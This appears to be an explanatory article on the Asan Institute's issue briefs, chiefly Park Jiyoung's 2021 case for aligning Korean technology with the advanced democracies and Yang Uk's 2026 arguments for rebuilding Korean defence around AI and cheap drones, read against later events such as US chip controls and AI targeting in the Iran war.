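# The Asan Institute's issue briefs on AI, technology and security

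## The Asan Institute and its issue briefs

The Asan Institute for Policy Studies is a think tank in Seoul that works on foreign and security policy. Its researchers publish issue briefs, which are short numbered papers in Korean, and translate some into English. The briefs usually cover North Korea's weapons, the alliance with the United States, and relations with China and Japan. A smaller group deals with technology: US–Chinese competition over chips and data networks, the use of AI and drones in war, and the rules that governments might agree on for both. Park Jiyoung, Shim Sangmin and Yang Uk wrote the main papers in that group.

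### Founder, leadership and outlook

Chung Mong-joon, often written M.J. Chung in English, founded the Asan Institute on 11 February 2008. According to the institute, its name comes from the pen name of his father, Chung Ju-yung, who founded the Hyundai Group. Chung Mong-joon served seven terms in the National Assembly, was a presidential candidate in 2002, and chaired the Grand National Party, the conservative party then in government, in 2009 and 2010. He remains the institute's honorary chairman.

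The institute's sources of funding are harder to establish. Its mission and leadership pages and its brochures list no donors and include no accounts. The board has a tie to the family's businesses through one of its two auditors, Ko Heung, who is the senior executive for legal affairs and compliance at HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering. Ko's predecessor, Oh Se-heon, came from the same company, according to the Asan Institute's staff pages (2023). These appointments are not evidence that the company steers the research, but they are relevant when the institute publishes on shipbuilding, as it did in a report proposing an allied shipbuilding enterprise in the Indo-Pacific.

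Yoon Young-kwan, a political scientist who was foreign minister in 2003 and 2004, has chaired the Asan Institute since March 2023. Its president, Choi Kang, previously worked at the state defence research institute, the National Security Council's secretariat and the national diplomatic academy. The trustees listed on the institute's Korean leadership page (*연구원 소개*) have similar careers. They include a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, former ambassadors to Washington and Tokyo, a former unification minister, and a retired general who was deputy commander of the joint US–Korean command. People with such careers know how policy gets made, but they are arguably unlikely to question whether the alliance with the United States should exist.

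The institute has no official position on these issues. It calls itself independent and non-partisan, and conservative and progressive panellists debate the same topic at its monthly policy forum. Its general outlook has to be inferred from the work it sponsors and publishes, which fairly clearly takes the US alliance as its starting point and treats North Korea as a military threat to deter. With RAND, the American defence research organisation, it produced reports on strengthening US nuclear assurance to South Korea and on North Korea's chemical, biological and cyber weapons. Its latest English brochure displays a brief on bringing US nuclear weapons back to Northeast Asia.

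Individual researchers cover the rest under their own names. According to the press office's summary of his findings, the Asan Institute's *아산정책硏, ‘북한의 2025년 군사활동 평가’* (2025), Yang counted only 17 official North Korean test launches in 2025, fewer than the year before. But he judged that the North's military weight had grown, chiefly because its troops had gained combat experience fighting for Russia. Lee Dong Gyu was wary of the Korean–Chinese summit of 5 January 2026. The two governments signed memoranda on the economy, climate and technology but made no progress on North Korea's nuclear weapons, Chinese structures in the Yellow Sea or China's curbs on Korean culture. According to the Asan Institute's press release on his brief, *아산정책硏, “한중 정상회담(2026.1.5)에서 나타난 중국의 의도와 대응 방안” 이슈브리프 발표* (2026), Lee concluded that Beijing wants Seoul to hold back from American efforts to contain China and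 to keep its distance from Japan.

### What the institute publishes

The Asan Institute describes an issue brief as a timely analysis of a current issue by a specialist. Asan Reports go into more depth, and the *International Security Outlook* has offered forecasts around a single keyword each year since 2015. The institute's English site also has sections for op-eds, an online journal, books and opinion surveys, and a press room.

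The numbering of the briefs can make one paper look like two. Yang (2026) published *한국의 드론 안보* ("South Korea's drone security") in Korean on 27 May 2026 as No. 2026-15. An English version, *South Korea’s Drone Security* (Yang, 2026), followed on 3 July as No. 2026-18(S), and its last lines identify it as a summary of 2026-15. The two texts are also not interchangeable. In English, Yang describes the threat and South Korea's weaknesses at some length but gives his remedies only in the opening summary. The Asan Institute's press release for the Korean original, *아산정책硏, ‘한국의 드론 안보’* (2026), includes more of them, among them a plan to divide wartime drone production among South Korea, the United States and Japan.

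Yang had also made part of the argument before the brief existed. *Middle East Drone War Looms on Korean Peninsula* (Yang, 2026), an op-ed, appeared on 17 March. A Korean newspaper-style piece, *한·미·일 드론 협력은 선택 아닌 필수* ("Korean–US–Japanese drone cooperation is a necessity, not a choice"; Yang, 2026), followed on 19 June. That makes five documents in under four months, but they all present one researcher's opinion, so the repetition is not corroboration.

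The institute also republishes opinion pieces that its researchers have written for newspapers, and files them in Korean under the label 기고 (contribution). According to a note at the foot of Shim (2023), *인공지능(AI)의 군사적 이용 문제에서 한국의 리더십을 기대한다* ("Hoping for Korean leadership on the military use of AI"), the article ran in the daily *Hankook Ilbo* on 17 February 2023 and is not the institute's official opinion. Readers therefore cannot quote it as "the Asan Institute's view". It is also a different kind of text, a column for a general audience that is about a page and a half long and has no references.

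There is little reason to treat an issue brief as official policy just because it lacks such a note. Briefs carry a researcher's name, and the press office attributes their judgements to that researcher or to the brief itself. Press release headlines begin with the institute's name, which makes it easy to mistake a brief's view for the institute's, but they announce only that the institute has published a paper. It is safest to read every brief as its author's argument, which the institute thought worth publishing.

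The "AI" tag on the Asan Institute's English site is a poor guide to the institute's papers on AI. In September 2025 it led to only two items, as a copy of the tag page shows. These were a summary of Choi Eunmi's brief on a summit between the Japanese prime minister and Donald Trump, and a column by Yoon titled "Living in an era of 25 percent peace probability". Neither is by Park, Shim or Yang, and neither seems from its title to be mainly about AI.

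### The three authors

Park Jiyoung trained as a nuclear engineer, with a doctorate from the University of Michigan, and later took a degree in public policy. From 2000 to 2012 Park worked at the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning, a state body that assesses research programmes, and for three of those years directed its centre for judging whether large R&D projects were worth funding. The Asan Institute's *Park Jiyoung* still lists Park as a senior fellow, but the biography is evidently old, since the newest publication it lists dates from 2011. The staff lists in the brochures of October 2023 and October 2024, and in the latest one, which covers 2025, include neither Park nor the Center for Science and Technology Policy, to which the biography assigns Park. The institute now divides its research among foreign policy and security, regional studies and public opinion, with no separate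 unit for technology.

Shim Sangmin is an international lawyer whose main field is climate and the environment. He wrote his Stanford dissertation on climate policy in the Korean electricity sector and headed the international law centre at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy before joining the institute. The Asan Institute's profile, *Shim Sangmin*, also mentions peace and security in the United Nations system, nuclear non-proliferation and state responsibility, which are all more relevant to military AI than climate law is. He signed the February 2023 column as a research fellow, but he does not appear in the 2023 brochure or the Asan Institute (2024) brochure, and is listed again in the latest one. While he was absent, the institute listed another lawyer with a similar name, Shin Sohyun, who specialised in cybersecurity and the law of war.

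Yang Uk is the only one whose presence at the institute is certain, because he signed the English drone summary as a research fellow in July 2026. He holds a doctorate in military strategy from the Korea National Defense University. He spent more than 20 years in the defence industry and private military business, and founded one of the country's first private military companies, IntelEdge, which he has since left. He has sat on advisory committees for the defence ministry and every branch of the armed forces, and he teaches at the Korea Military Academy. This background gives him close knowledge of the services, but he is not a detached observer of what they buy. According to the latest brochure, he also directs the institute's publication and communications department, which may help explain why his drone paper circulated so widely.

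None of the three is an AI researcher. They rely on other people's work to understand what AI systems can do, and their own expertise is in how a government should respond.

### How a brief is built

*미중 패권경쟁과 기술 디커플링* ("US–China hegemonic competition and technology decoupling") (Park, 2021) is a fairly typical issue brief. The institute published it on 21 April 2021 as No. 2021-12, and it is ten pages long, including notes.

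Park starts with the Strategic Competition Act, a 281-page bill on countering China together with allies, which US senators had introduced that month. After briefly stating what is at stake for Korea, Park describes how China moved from cheap manufacturing to 5G networks and AI, then picks out the technologies the bill covers and the partner countries it names. A third part deals with the implications for states caught between the two powers. In the last part, Park advises Seoul to keep Korean technology strong and compatible with that of the advanced democracies.

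Park relies on existing sources and adds no survey, dataset or model. One of the two charts comes from the McKinsey Global Institute and the other from the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research body. The ten notes cite government documents, press reports and other institutes' analyses. Park also says Beijing issued its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* in 2016 rather than 2015, an error that suggests haste.

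That is no great fault in a paper meant to be timely, but it limits what the form can do. A brief of this kind can make a reasoned policy case, and a reader can check the steps, e.g. whether the bill contains what Park reports and whether the advice follows from it. It cannot supply new data, and its predictions are untested. Park expected the bill to pass "soon" but gave no date or probability, so nobody can judge how accurate the prediction was. Yang's English summary has many more numbers, including an output of four million Ukrainian drones in 2025, but no notes showing where they came from. The institute collects its own data mainly through opinion polls.

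### South Korea's position

South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, which stations troops there, and its capital is close to its land border with a nuclear-armed enemy. In December 2022 several North Korean drones crossed the border and entered Seoul's airspace, and South Korean helicopters and fighter jets failed to shoot them down, as Yang recalls in his March op-ed. Such incidents explain the interest in low-cost mass, meaning large numbers of cheap drones that an army expects to use up like ammunition. They also explain the worry about command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. In the institute's 2025 poll, 85.8% of respondents wanted closer ties with the United States if its rivalry with China continued, and 14.2% preferred China. The share favouring the United States was 75.1% in 2024, but about a tenth of respondents that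 year were counted on neither side, and none were in 2025. Part of the rise may therefore come from a change in how the pollsters asked the question or counted the answers.

South Korea's economic interests are more mixed. The country is a major exporter of chips, especially memory chips, which store data, and China is a large market for them. AI data centres have raised demand for memory so steeply that the Korea Development Institute, a state economic research body, devoted the July 2026 issue of its policy magazine to the boom, under the title *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026) ("The chip industry, from crisis to supercycle"). However, economists at AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, warn in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) that reliance on memory leaves the country exposed to swings in world demand and to US technology controls,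 and that a shortage of chip designers makes it hard to move into logic chips, which process data.

South Korea is often considered a middle power in diplomacy, a state with less influence than the great powers but enough to shape international rules. It has tried to use that influence on military AI. It started REAIM, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, with the Netherlands. The first took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 with participants from more than 80 countries, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024). The hardest subject in military AI is lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026.

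Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods or know-how abroad. In the contest over chips, they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. American controls directly affect Samsung and SK Hynix, because both Korean companies run memory plants in China and need foreign equipment to keep them up to date. Technology decoupling is the wider separation of the US and Chinese technology systems, including supply chains, standards and research. South Korea has more to lose from decoupling than most countries because it sells to China and relies on the United States for its defence.

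## The case for aligning Korean technology with the advanced democracies

In April 2021 Park argued that South Korea could no longer expect to get through the US–Chinese contest without losses and should keep its technology compatible with that of the advanced democracies. Her brief came out 18 months before the main US chip controls, so later events are a fair test of its argument.

### Park's argument

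Park begins with the order in which she expected the two technology systems to separate, starting with digital products and networks. In 2020 the Trump administration had launched the Clean Network, a programme to keep Chinese companies out of 5G and cloud services, and in February 2021 Joe Biden ordered a review of American supply chains for chips, batteries, rare earths and medicines. Park expected global infrastructure to separate next and scientific research last. She thought a split in research would do more damage and last longer than a split in parts. She does not explain why at length, but a manufacturer can often find another supplier within a year or two, whereas a country that loses access to foreign researchers and basic patents has to train people and redo the work.

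In Park's account, chips became the first battleground because Chinese companies dominated digital payments and smartphones at home but had a very small share of the chips those businesses run on. By controlling chips, Washington could slow many Chinese industries at once. Park also points to Western governments' complaints that technology flowed one way into China while China kept its own market closed.

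Park took the Strategic Competition Act, which senators had just introduced, as a sign that the split would widen. The bill would have created a State Department office to coordinate technology policy with other democracies in seven fields: AI, 5G and other wireless networks, chip production, biotechnology, quantum computing, surveillance tools such as face recognition, and fibre-optic cables. The partners would also have coordinated subsidies and limits on technology transfer. For digital agreements, the bill named the EU, Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Park noted that South Korea was missing from the list. Its absence is weak evidence of exclusion, though, because the list left room for other suitable countries and covered only digital agreements.

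Park worried that a neutral South Korea would be absent when these countries wrote the rules and standards for new technology, and that its industries would suffer for it. She feared that a country that had always struggled with its location would become a technological island in a digital age when location matters less. This is the least supported step in the brief, since Park puts it largely as a question and gives no case of a Korean company that lost out in this way. Chinese and Korean companies also work together in 3GPP, the body that sets standards for mobile networks, so a country can take part in at least some standards work without choosing a side.

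Park first advises building technology that other countries need, because it gives Seoul bargaining power. She also recommends making Korean products compatible with the advanced economies' standards, which would leave more options open if the split deepened. She says Korea's data rules are more protectionist than those of the advanced economies and asks whether they are widening the gap. That is a fairly clear hint that Seoul should loosen them, although she names no rule to repeal.

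She also wants South Korea to work with the EU, Japan, Australia and Taiwan. Decoupling hurts them in similar ways, she argues, and they could act together to limit the damage from a fight between two great powers. This differs from simply joining the American side. Her model is the EU, which had concluded an investment agreement with China in December 2020 while helping to write US-led digital rules. The example became less persuasive in May 2021, when the European Parliament froze ratification of the agreement after Beijing sanctioned several MEPs.

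### What became of the bill

Park expected the bill to pass soon, but it never became law in that form. The Senate folded it into a larger package, the US Innovation and Competition Act, and approved that by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021. The House did not pass the same text, and after a year of negotiation Congress settled on the narrower CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on 9 August 2022. This act left out most of the diplomatic provisions that had interested Park. A legal guide, Chambers' *US CHIPS Act of 2022, Inflation Reduction Act and Their Implications*, puts the federal money at about $280 billion. Only about $52 billion of that was for the chip industry.

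She was right about the direction, however. Washington was also promoting "Chip 4", a proposed grouping with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Chang and Hong, in *CHIPS Act*, a commentary for the Korea Economic Institute of America, treated the law and the grouping as parts of the same contest with China. The omission Park had noticed did not last, because this time Washington wanted South Korea included. In December 2025 Seoul also signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led statement on AI supply chains.

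### US controls and Chinese technology

Park's bolder forecast was that American restrictions would cause China's advanced industries to stagnate and seriously hold back its technology, however much Beijing spent on research. The US government restricted exports of certain AI chips to China in August 2022, and on 7 October it added broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Oh Jong-hyuk, a China specialist at the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), a state research body, gives the thresholds. The chip controls applied to processors that could perform 300 trillion operations a second and move data at 600 gigabytes a second. The equipment controls applied to machines for making:

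- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, where a smaller number means a more advanced process;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

Washington updated the controls on 17 October 2023, according to Benson (2023), in *New Frontiers in the ROK-U.S. Economic Security Relationship*.

For chips, the forecast has held up reasonably well. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, which its supplier had made without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits. Chan (2025), in *Geopolitics and Global Value Chain in East Asia*, calls this an early breakthrough but finds that making advanced chips without American tools is still costly and slow. Goldman Sachs expects China's shortage of 7-nanometre wafers to fall from 92% to 34% over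 ten years, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). If the bank is right, China will still be short of these chips almost two decades after TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began mass-producing that generation in 2018.

The forecast failed for AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best closed American ones and cost much less to develop. In *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, write that the shortage of computing power probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations, such as better memory management. If so, the controls caused some of the progress that Park expected them to prevent. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have since released many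 of the strongest models with downloadable weights, although the best American models are still some months ahead.

The controls also changed too often for a clean test. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. A few months later it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. The South Korean foreign ministry's economic security centre covered both changes in its newsletter, *경제안보 Review*, in No. 25-10 (2025) and No. 25-16. That December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Washington arguably never kept up the restrictions Park had in mind, but she also treated Chinese technology as a single thing that would advance or stall together, and chips and AI models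 have progressed quite differently.

### What alignment costs Samsung and SK Hynix

Park accepts that South Korea will bear losses but does not estimate them, which is where her case is most open to criticism. Chips made up 24.4% of Korean exports in 2025, according to AMRO (2026). In *The Role of South Korea in the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain Strategy*, Stangarone (2023) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix together had about half the world market for NAND flash in 2022. The two companies make a large part of their memory in China, around 40% according to a paper reposted on the blog ykl1215, which also puts SK Hynix's revenue from China at 25% of its total in the third quarter of 2022. SK Hynix also agreed to buy Intel's flash plants in Dalian in a deal worth $9 billion. *The Export Control Architecture*, published on the anonymous site kmoonshot, puts Samsung's plant in Xi'an at about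 40% of the company's flash output. The blog and the anonymous site are informal sources, so their figures are best treated as rough, but nobody seriously disputes that the exposure is large.

The companies cannot move these plants, and if US controls block new machines, the plants lose value even while they keep running. Beijing can also retaliate, as it did against Korean businesses in 2017 after Seoul accepted an American missile-defence system. The Korean government worried about such retaliation when it was considering Chip 4 in July 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Government Begins Full Review of 'Chip4'... US-Led Semiconductor Alliance*.

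Being an ally does not guarantee good treatment either. Washington at first exempted the Korean plants by making them "validated end users", which can receive controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment. It revoked that status in August 2025 and then gave both companies licences for 2026 only, so they now depend on a decision it can change every year. GMF's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft* likens Korean complaints about US subsidy laws and controls to those of Europeans, and calls unilateral technology policy double-edged. Benson, who is broadly sympathetic to the controls, thinks governments need to find ways to offset the costs of the controls.

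Some critics favor only partial alignment. Asia Economy's *Korea Should Seek Cooperation with China through a 'Half-Gap' Strategy* reports a proposal by Lee Woo-geun, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He wants South Korea to keep an overwhelming lead in advanced chips but settle for a smaller one in general-purpose chips, where it could cooperate with China. The proposal fits the controls quite well, since they don't cover most older chips.

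The costs extend well beyond the two big chipmakers. In August 2022 the Asan Institute and Kharon, an American risk-data company, published a joint report, longer than an issue brief, on what foreign sanctions and trade controls meant for Korean business. Priscilla Kim, Edmund Xu and colleagues (2022), in *글로벌 규제가 한국 경제에 주는 함의* ("What global regulation means for the Korean economy"), show how a routine sale can become a legal risk. In one case, the Chinese circuit-board maker Shennan Circuits invited bids for a Korean company's optical inspection machine. Shennan counted Huawei as a key customer, and its main shareholder belonged to a Chinese aviation group on the US list of military end users. In another, a Chinese military electronics institute on a US trade blacklist sought Korean lens-measuring equipment, and a Hong Kong reseller won the tender.

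Kim and colleagues conclude that Korean companies should check their buyers, and their buyers' owners, much more carefully. Kharon sells data for such checks, and many of the case records are its own, so outsiders cannot easily verify them. The cases show that sensitive sales happen, but not how common they are. They do illustrate what alignment would require of smaller exporters, who would have to investigate Chinese customers whose ownership is hard to trace.

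The best reply to these objections is that neutrality would not protect Korean companies either. Kim and colleagues explain that a foreign-made product can fall under US export rules if American content makes up more than 25% of its value. Since 2020 another rule has stopped Huawei from receiving foreign goods made with certain American technology or software. Both rules apply whatever policy Seoul adopts, and Samsung and SK Hynix cannot run modern plants without American equipment. An ally can at least ask for exemptions, and the Korean plants had one for almost three years.

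Korean dependence on China was falling in any case. China's share of South Korea's memory exports fell from 45.7% in 2018 to 31.7% in 2024, according to KIEP's *An Analysis of South Korea’s Global Competitiveness in Memory and System Semiconductors* (2025). These two figures do not show how much of the fall came before the controls. But KIEP also finds that Korean memory has become less competitive since its peak in 2018, and Chinese makers such as CXMT are expanding quickly, so Korean companies would probably have lost Chinese customers anyway. Magunna, in *South Korea’s economic security agenda and the influence of the private sector*, argues that companies played a key part in the retreat from China. In 2025, three years into the controls, chip exports reached a record $173.4 billion, according to AMRO. Much of that came from a boom in demand for AI memory, which may be hiding losses that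 will show when prices fall.

The reply works well against neutrality but is much less useful for deciding how far Seoul should support further controls. On that question, more recent Asan writing is less confident about the United States than Park was. *심화되는 무질서* (2026) ("Deepening disorder"), an issue brief published under the institute's name rather than a researcher's, describes American allies as shaken by tariffs and demands to share costs. In an opinion piece, *새해 4월 미·중 정상 베이징 회동… 세계 신호등 될 국제 이벤트* (2025), Kim Heung-chong, a visiting senior fellow, expected middle powers in 2026 to drift in a coalition without a centre. He also saw the United States, Europe and China each proposing its own rules for technology. This is a problem for Park's advice, which assumes that the advanced democracies will agree on one set of standards with which Korean technology can be compatible.

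### South Korea's AI strategy

South Korean policy has since moved towards "sovereign AI", which means models and computing capacity under national control. The idea was unpopular at first, and critics dismissed it as marketing for the internet company Naver, where its best-known advocate, Ha Jung-woo, was then head of AI. According to The Diplomat (2025), they changed their minds because of DeepSeek. If a Chinese start-up could train a strong model for a reported $6 million, a country of South Korea's size could presumably do so too. That figure covers only the final training run. Ha became the president's senior secretary for AI in June 2025.

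The government's plan for 2026–2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) ("Korea's AI action plan"), came out in February 2026. A national AI strategy committee drafted it over three months and about a hundred meetings. Its goal is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice means third, behind the United States and China. The plan has three parts: building an environment for AI innovation, spreading AI through industry, government and the regions, and contributing to a global society in which everyone benefits from AI. These parts cover 12 fields, including computing infrastructure, talent, Korean models, looser regulation, culture and defence.

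South Korea has some grounds for aiming at third place. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, writing for the Asia Society, note that a Stanford University index places it among the leading countries in AI, alongside the United States, China and India. But "top three" is hard to test unless the government says which ranking it means, and a country can do well on such an index without having a model that foreigners want to use.

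The plan closely follows Park's first piece of advice, since nearly all of it is about building strategic technology at home. One of its fields also covers international initiatives. ETRI, a state electronics research institute, describes South Korea as building its own models and infrastructure while expanding cooperation abroad, which is roughly the combination Park wanted.

Sovereign AI differs from Park's brief in other respects. According to a column in the *Herald Business* (헤럴드경제), the government wants Korean models to be a global alternative to both American and Chinese ones, and wants to keep data that matter to national security in the country. Park wanted Korean technology to align with that of the advanced democracies, and she saw protective data rules as a handicap. The two aims can coexist if the category of security-related data stays narrow, but governments often find it convenient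 to widen it.

Independence is also difficult in practice. The state is offering more than 200 billion won to the winners of a contest to build sovereign models, and part of the money will be spent on renting graphics processors, which mostly come from Nvidia. Naver Cloud, part of the company where Ha had argued for sovereign AI, was one of two entrants eliminated early, in January 2026. The science ministry ruled that Naver's model was not independent enough, after critics pointed out that it reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

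## The case for rebuilding Korean defence around AI and cheap drones

South Korea has world-class chip, battery and telecoms industries, but Yang thinks it is slow to turn them into military strength. He made this case in his drone brief of May 2026 and in opinion pieces published between March and June. He claims that armies now win by using up and replacing cheap drones in huge numbers, and that they also win by using AI to decide faster than the enemy. The evidence for the claim about drones is considerably better.

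### Drones as ammunition

Yang starts with Ukraine, which by his figures acquired 800,000 drones in 2023 and two million in 2024, and is aiming for about eight million in 2026. In 2024 it acquired 1.5 million FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from an on-board camera. Ukraine credits them with about 60% of Russian losses, though Yang notes that this is Ukraine's own estimate. Russia launched about 800 Iranian-designed Shahed-136 attack drones a month in 2024 and more than 4,000 a month in 2025. Both sides now watch the front so closely that they can hit almost anything that moves in a strip 10 to 20 kilometres deep.

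Yang concludes that the rate of loss and the capacity to replace what is lost now matter more than the quality of any single weapon. He sees the same pattern in the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran sent cheap drones to use up the defenders' interceptor missiles, then fired ballistic and cruise missiles. By his conservative count, US and allied defences intercepted at least 3,000 drones and nearly 1,000 missiles. The United States also used several hundred LUCAS drones, a cheap copy of the Shahed.

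Yang takes his cost comparison from a 2025 conference paper by Laviniu Bojor and colleagues:

| Weapon | Cost | Target | Target's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | $1,000 | Tank | $5,000,000 | 5,000:1 |
| FPV drone | $1,000 | Armoured vehicle | $1,500,000 | 1,500:1 |
| Shahed-136 | $30,000 | Patriot PAC-3 interceptor | $4,000,000 | 133:1 |
| Lancet attack drone | $35,000 | M777 howitzer | $3,000,000 | 86:1 |
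| Terra A1 interceptor drone | $3,000 | Shahed-136 | $30,000 | 10:1 |

The ratios hold only if every drone hits. If it takes ten FPV drones to destroy a tank, 5,000 to 1 becomes 500 to 1, which is still an excellent return. The last row probably matters most for South Korea, because in that case the defender has the cheaper weapon. In the English version, Yang leaves out the table and writes that the economics "fundamentally favor the attacker", so English readers don't see this exception.

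He also thinks mass drone attacks wear down command and control. Drones that come in low from several directions force commanders to keep identifying targets and making decisions, which slows them even if they shoot down every drone. This is plausible, but he cites no measurements of it from either war.

### What North Korea is learning

Yang considers North Korea, whose troops have fought for Russia, one of the fastest learners from the war in Ukraine. North Korea has shown off attack drones with ranges of up to 100 kilometres, others that can fly more than 1,000, and some made of cardboard. He says it has sent over 10,000 workers to help build drones in Russia, though the English version adds "reportedly". He also describes a production network in which Iran supplies designs, Russia combat experience, China electronics and North Korea labour.

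In March 2026 North Korea held an exercise in which attack drones struck first, anti-tank missiles followed, and tanks advanced last. Yang calls this a North Korean "drone kill chain". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. He expects that in a war, thousands of short-range drones would attack guard posts, artillery observers and headquarters near the border, and cut off reinforcements and medical evacuation. Hundreds of long-range drones and rockets would meanwhile use up South Korea's Patriot and Cheongung-II interceptors. North Korea would then fire its scarcer missiles at air bases such as Osan and at command centres in Seoul, Pyeongtaek and Gyeryongdae.

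In *Countering North Korea's Growing Drone Threat*, a commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS, Nah (2026) also sees North Korean copies of Russian and Ukrainian drones as an acute threat to South Korea and Japan.

There is less evidence on AI. Kim Jong Un said in August 2024 that North Korea would add AI to its drones, and in March 2025 its state media described attack drones already equipped with it. Yang concedes that nobody knows whether North Korea has built advanced autonomous weapons. He thinks the country could make hundreds of thousands to millions of drones a year if it fully applied the lessons of Ukraine, but he cites no data on factories or parts. The English version omits this range and says that North Korea may become one of the world's largest producers of expendable military drones.

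### Yang's recommendations

South Korea has about 1,200 military drones, compared with roughly 12,000 in the United States and 5,000 in China, according to Yang's op-ed of 17 March. Counting aircraft this way is close to the habit he criticises in the brief, where his main complaint is that Seoul still buys drones as individual high-performance platforms and has no doctrine for fighting with weapons it expects to lose. He is scathing about the defence ministry's plan to train 500,000 "drone warriors", which would teach conscripts to fly drones without settling how they would fight.

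Procurement rules made matters worse. From the mid-2000s until 2020, the government reserved military drone contracts for small companies, which kept out the large manufacturers that could have mass-produced them.

Yang's answer is what he calls drone security, a country's ability to keep finding, deciding and striking while it loses drones and communications. He wants Seoul to:

- treat cheap drones as ammunition, plan for them separately from durable ones, and write a doctrine for drone warfare that suits Korea;
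- build a layered defence with cheap interceptors, AI-based detection, jamming, interceptor drones and lasers, and develop it together with attack drones;
- join up the armed forces, police and local authorities, which now defend separately against drones;
- set aside radio frequencies for drones and build a next-generation communications network;
- free the services to plan drone operations, and involve intelligence agencies, universities and companies in development;
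- assess its dependence on foreign parts, the data security of foreign drones, and cooperation among North Korea, China and Russia;
- make drones a strategic industry with Korean motors, batteries, sensors and communications modules, open to both large companies and start-ups;
- put drones on the agenda of the Korean and US defence ministers' regular meeting, then extend cooperation to Japan, including joint development and wartime production.

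The English version leaves out the criticism of the "drone warriors" plan, the history of the procurement rule and the diplomatic steps. Yang's June op-ed goes further than either version on who should make what. South Korea would build short-range attack drones, Japan would build maritime drones and key parts, and the United States would build the AI for autonomous operation.

Some of these aims conflict. Yang wants drones cheap enough to throw away but free of Chinese parts, on which Korean makers depend heavily, and he does not estimate what such a drone would cost. He also wants intelligence agencies to help develop drones because they have flexible budgets and can work in secret. Yet he says the current political pressure on the military stems from the affair over drone flights to Pyongyang, and giving intelligence agencies a larger role would make such operations harder to oversee.

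### Speed of decision

The claim about speed comes mainly from two opinion pieces. In his 6 March column on human intelligence in AI-based war, Yang writes that finding and attacking a target took about two days at the end of the Cold War. Better weapons cut this to hours, and by the 2003 operation to capture Saddam Hussein it took about 30 minutes. These gains came before today's AI. Yang credits AI with shortening the slowest step, finding the target, and says it can do in hours what once took dozens of analysts several months.

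He adds that AI is useless if the information fed into it is wrong, so armies still need human sources. He therefore objects to cuts in South Korea's military intelligence and counter-intelligence commands. Yang's April op-ed makes a similar point about a plan to reduce guards at frontline outposts to about a quarter of their number. He argues that people still have to respond when sensors detect an intruder.

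Yang's magazine article of 18 May, on the questions that the Iran war raises for Korean defence, is bolder. He writes there that speed of decision will probably settle who wins wars. Korean procurement assumes years of testing before mass production, while the software in drones changes in weeks or months, so the forces risk using new equipment in old ways. Start-ups also struggle to get defence data, places to test and certification. He makes five proposals:

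1. Rebuild command and control around AI.
2. Acquire low-cost mass, mainly drones and other unmanned systems.
3. Treat large data stores and cloud computing for AI as strategic assets.
4. Connect private AI companies with the armed forces.
5. Develop ways to control AI and manage its speed, as part of deterrence.

### AI in the Iran war

US forces used AI to choose targets in Iran. They relied on the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sensors on one screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software marks possible targets and ranks the forces that could strike them. An officer then picks an option and orders the strike. The system included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck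 in 38 days.

It is harder to say how much of that pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Its most concrete evidence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). But Cooper was describing his own campaign, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. Al-Monitor (2026) could only assume that it had played a central role.

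Yang also credits AI with the quick killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Press accounts emphasise older methods. CBS News' *CIA intelligence led to strike that killed Khamenei in Iran, source says* describes months of CIA tracking. According to The News International, Israel had hacked traffic cameras and phone networks, and the Americans had a human source. AI may well have helped sort the intercepted data, but these accounts support Yang's claims about human sources better than his claims about AI.

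The larger problem is that speed did not end the war. Yang wrote in May that the United States had disabled Iran's military system in a short time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was in effect blockaded. In July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Cooper maintains that the campaign met its military goals in under 40 days. One war cannot settle the matter, but Iran's endurance fits Yang's argument about attrition much better than his argument about speed.

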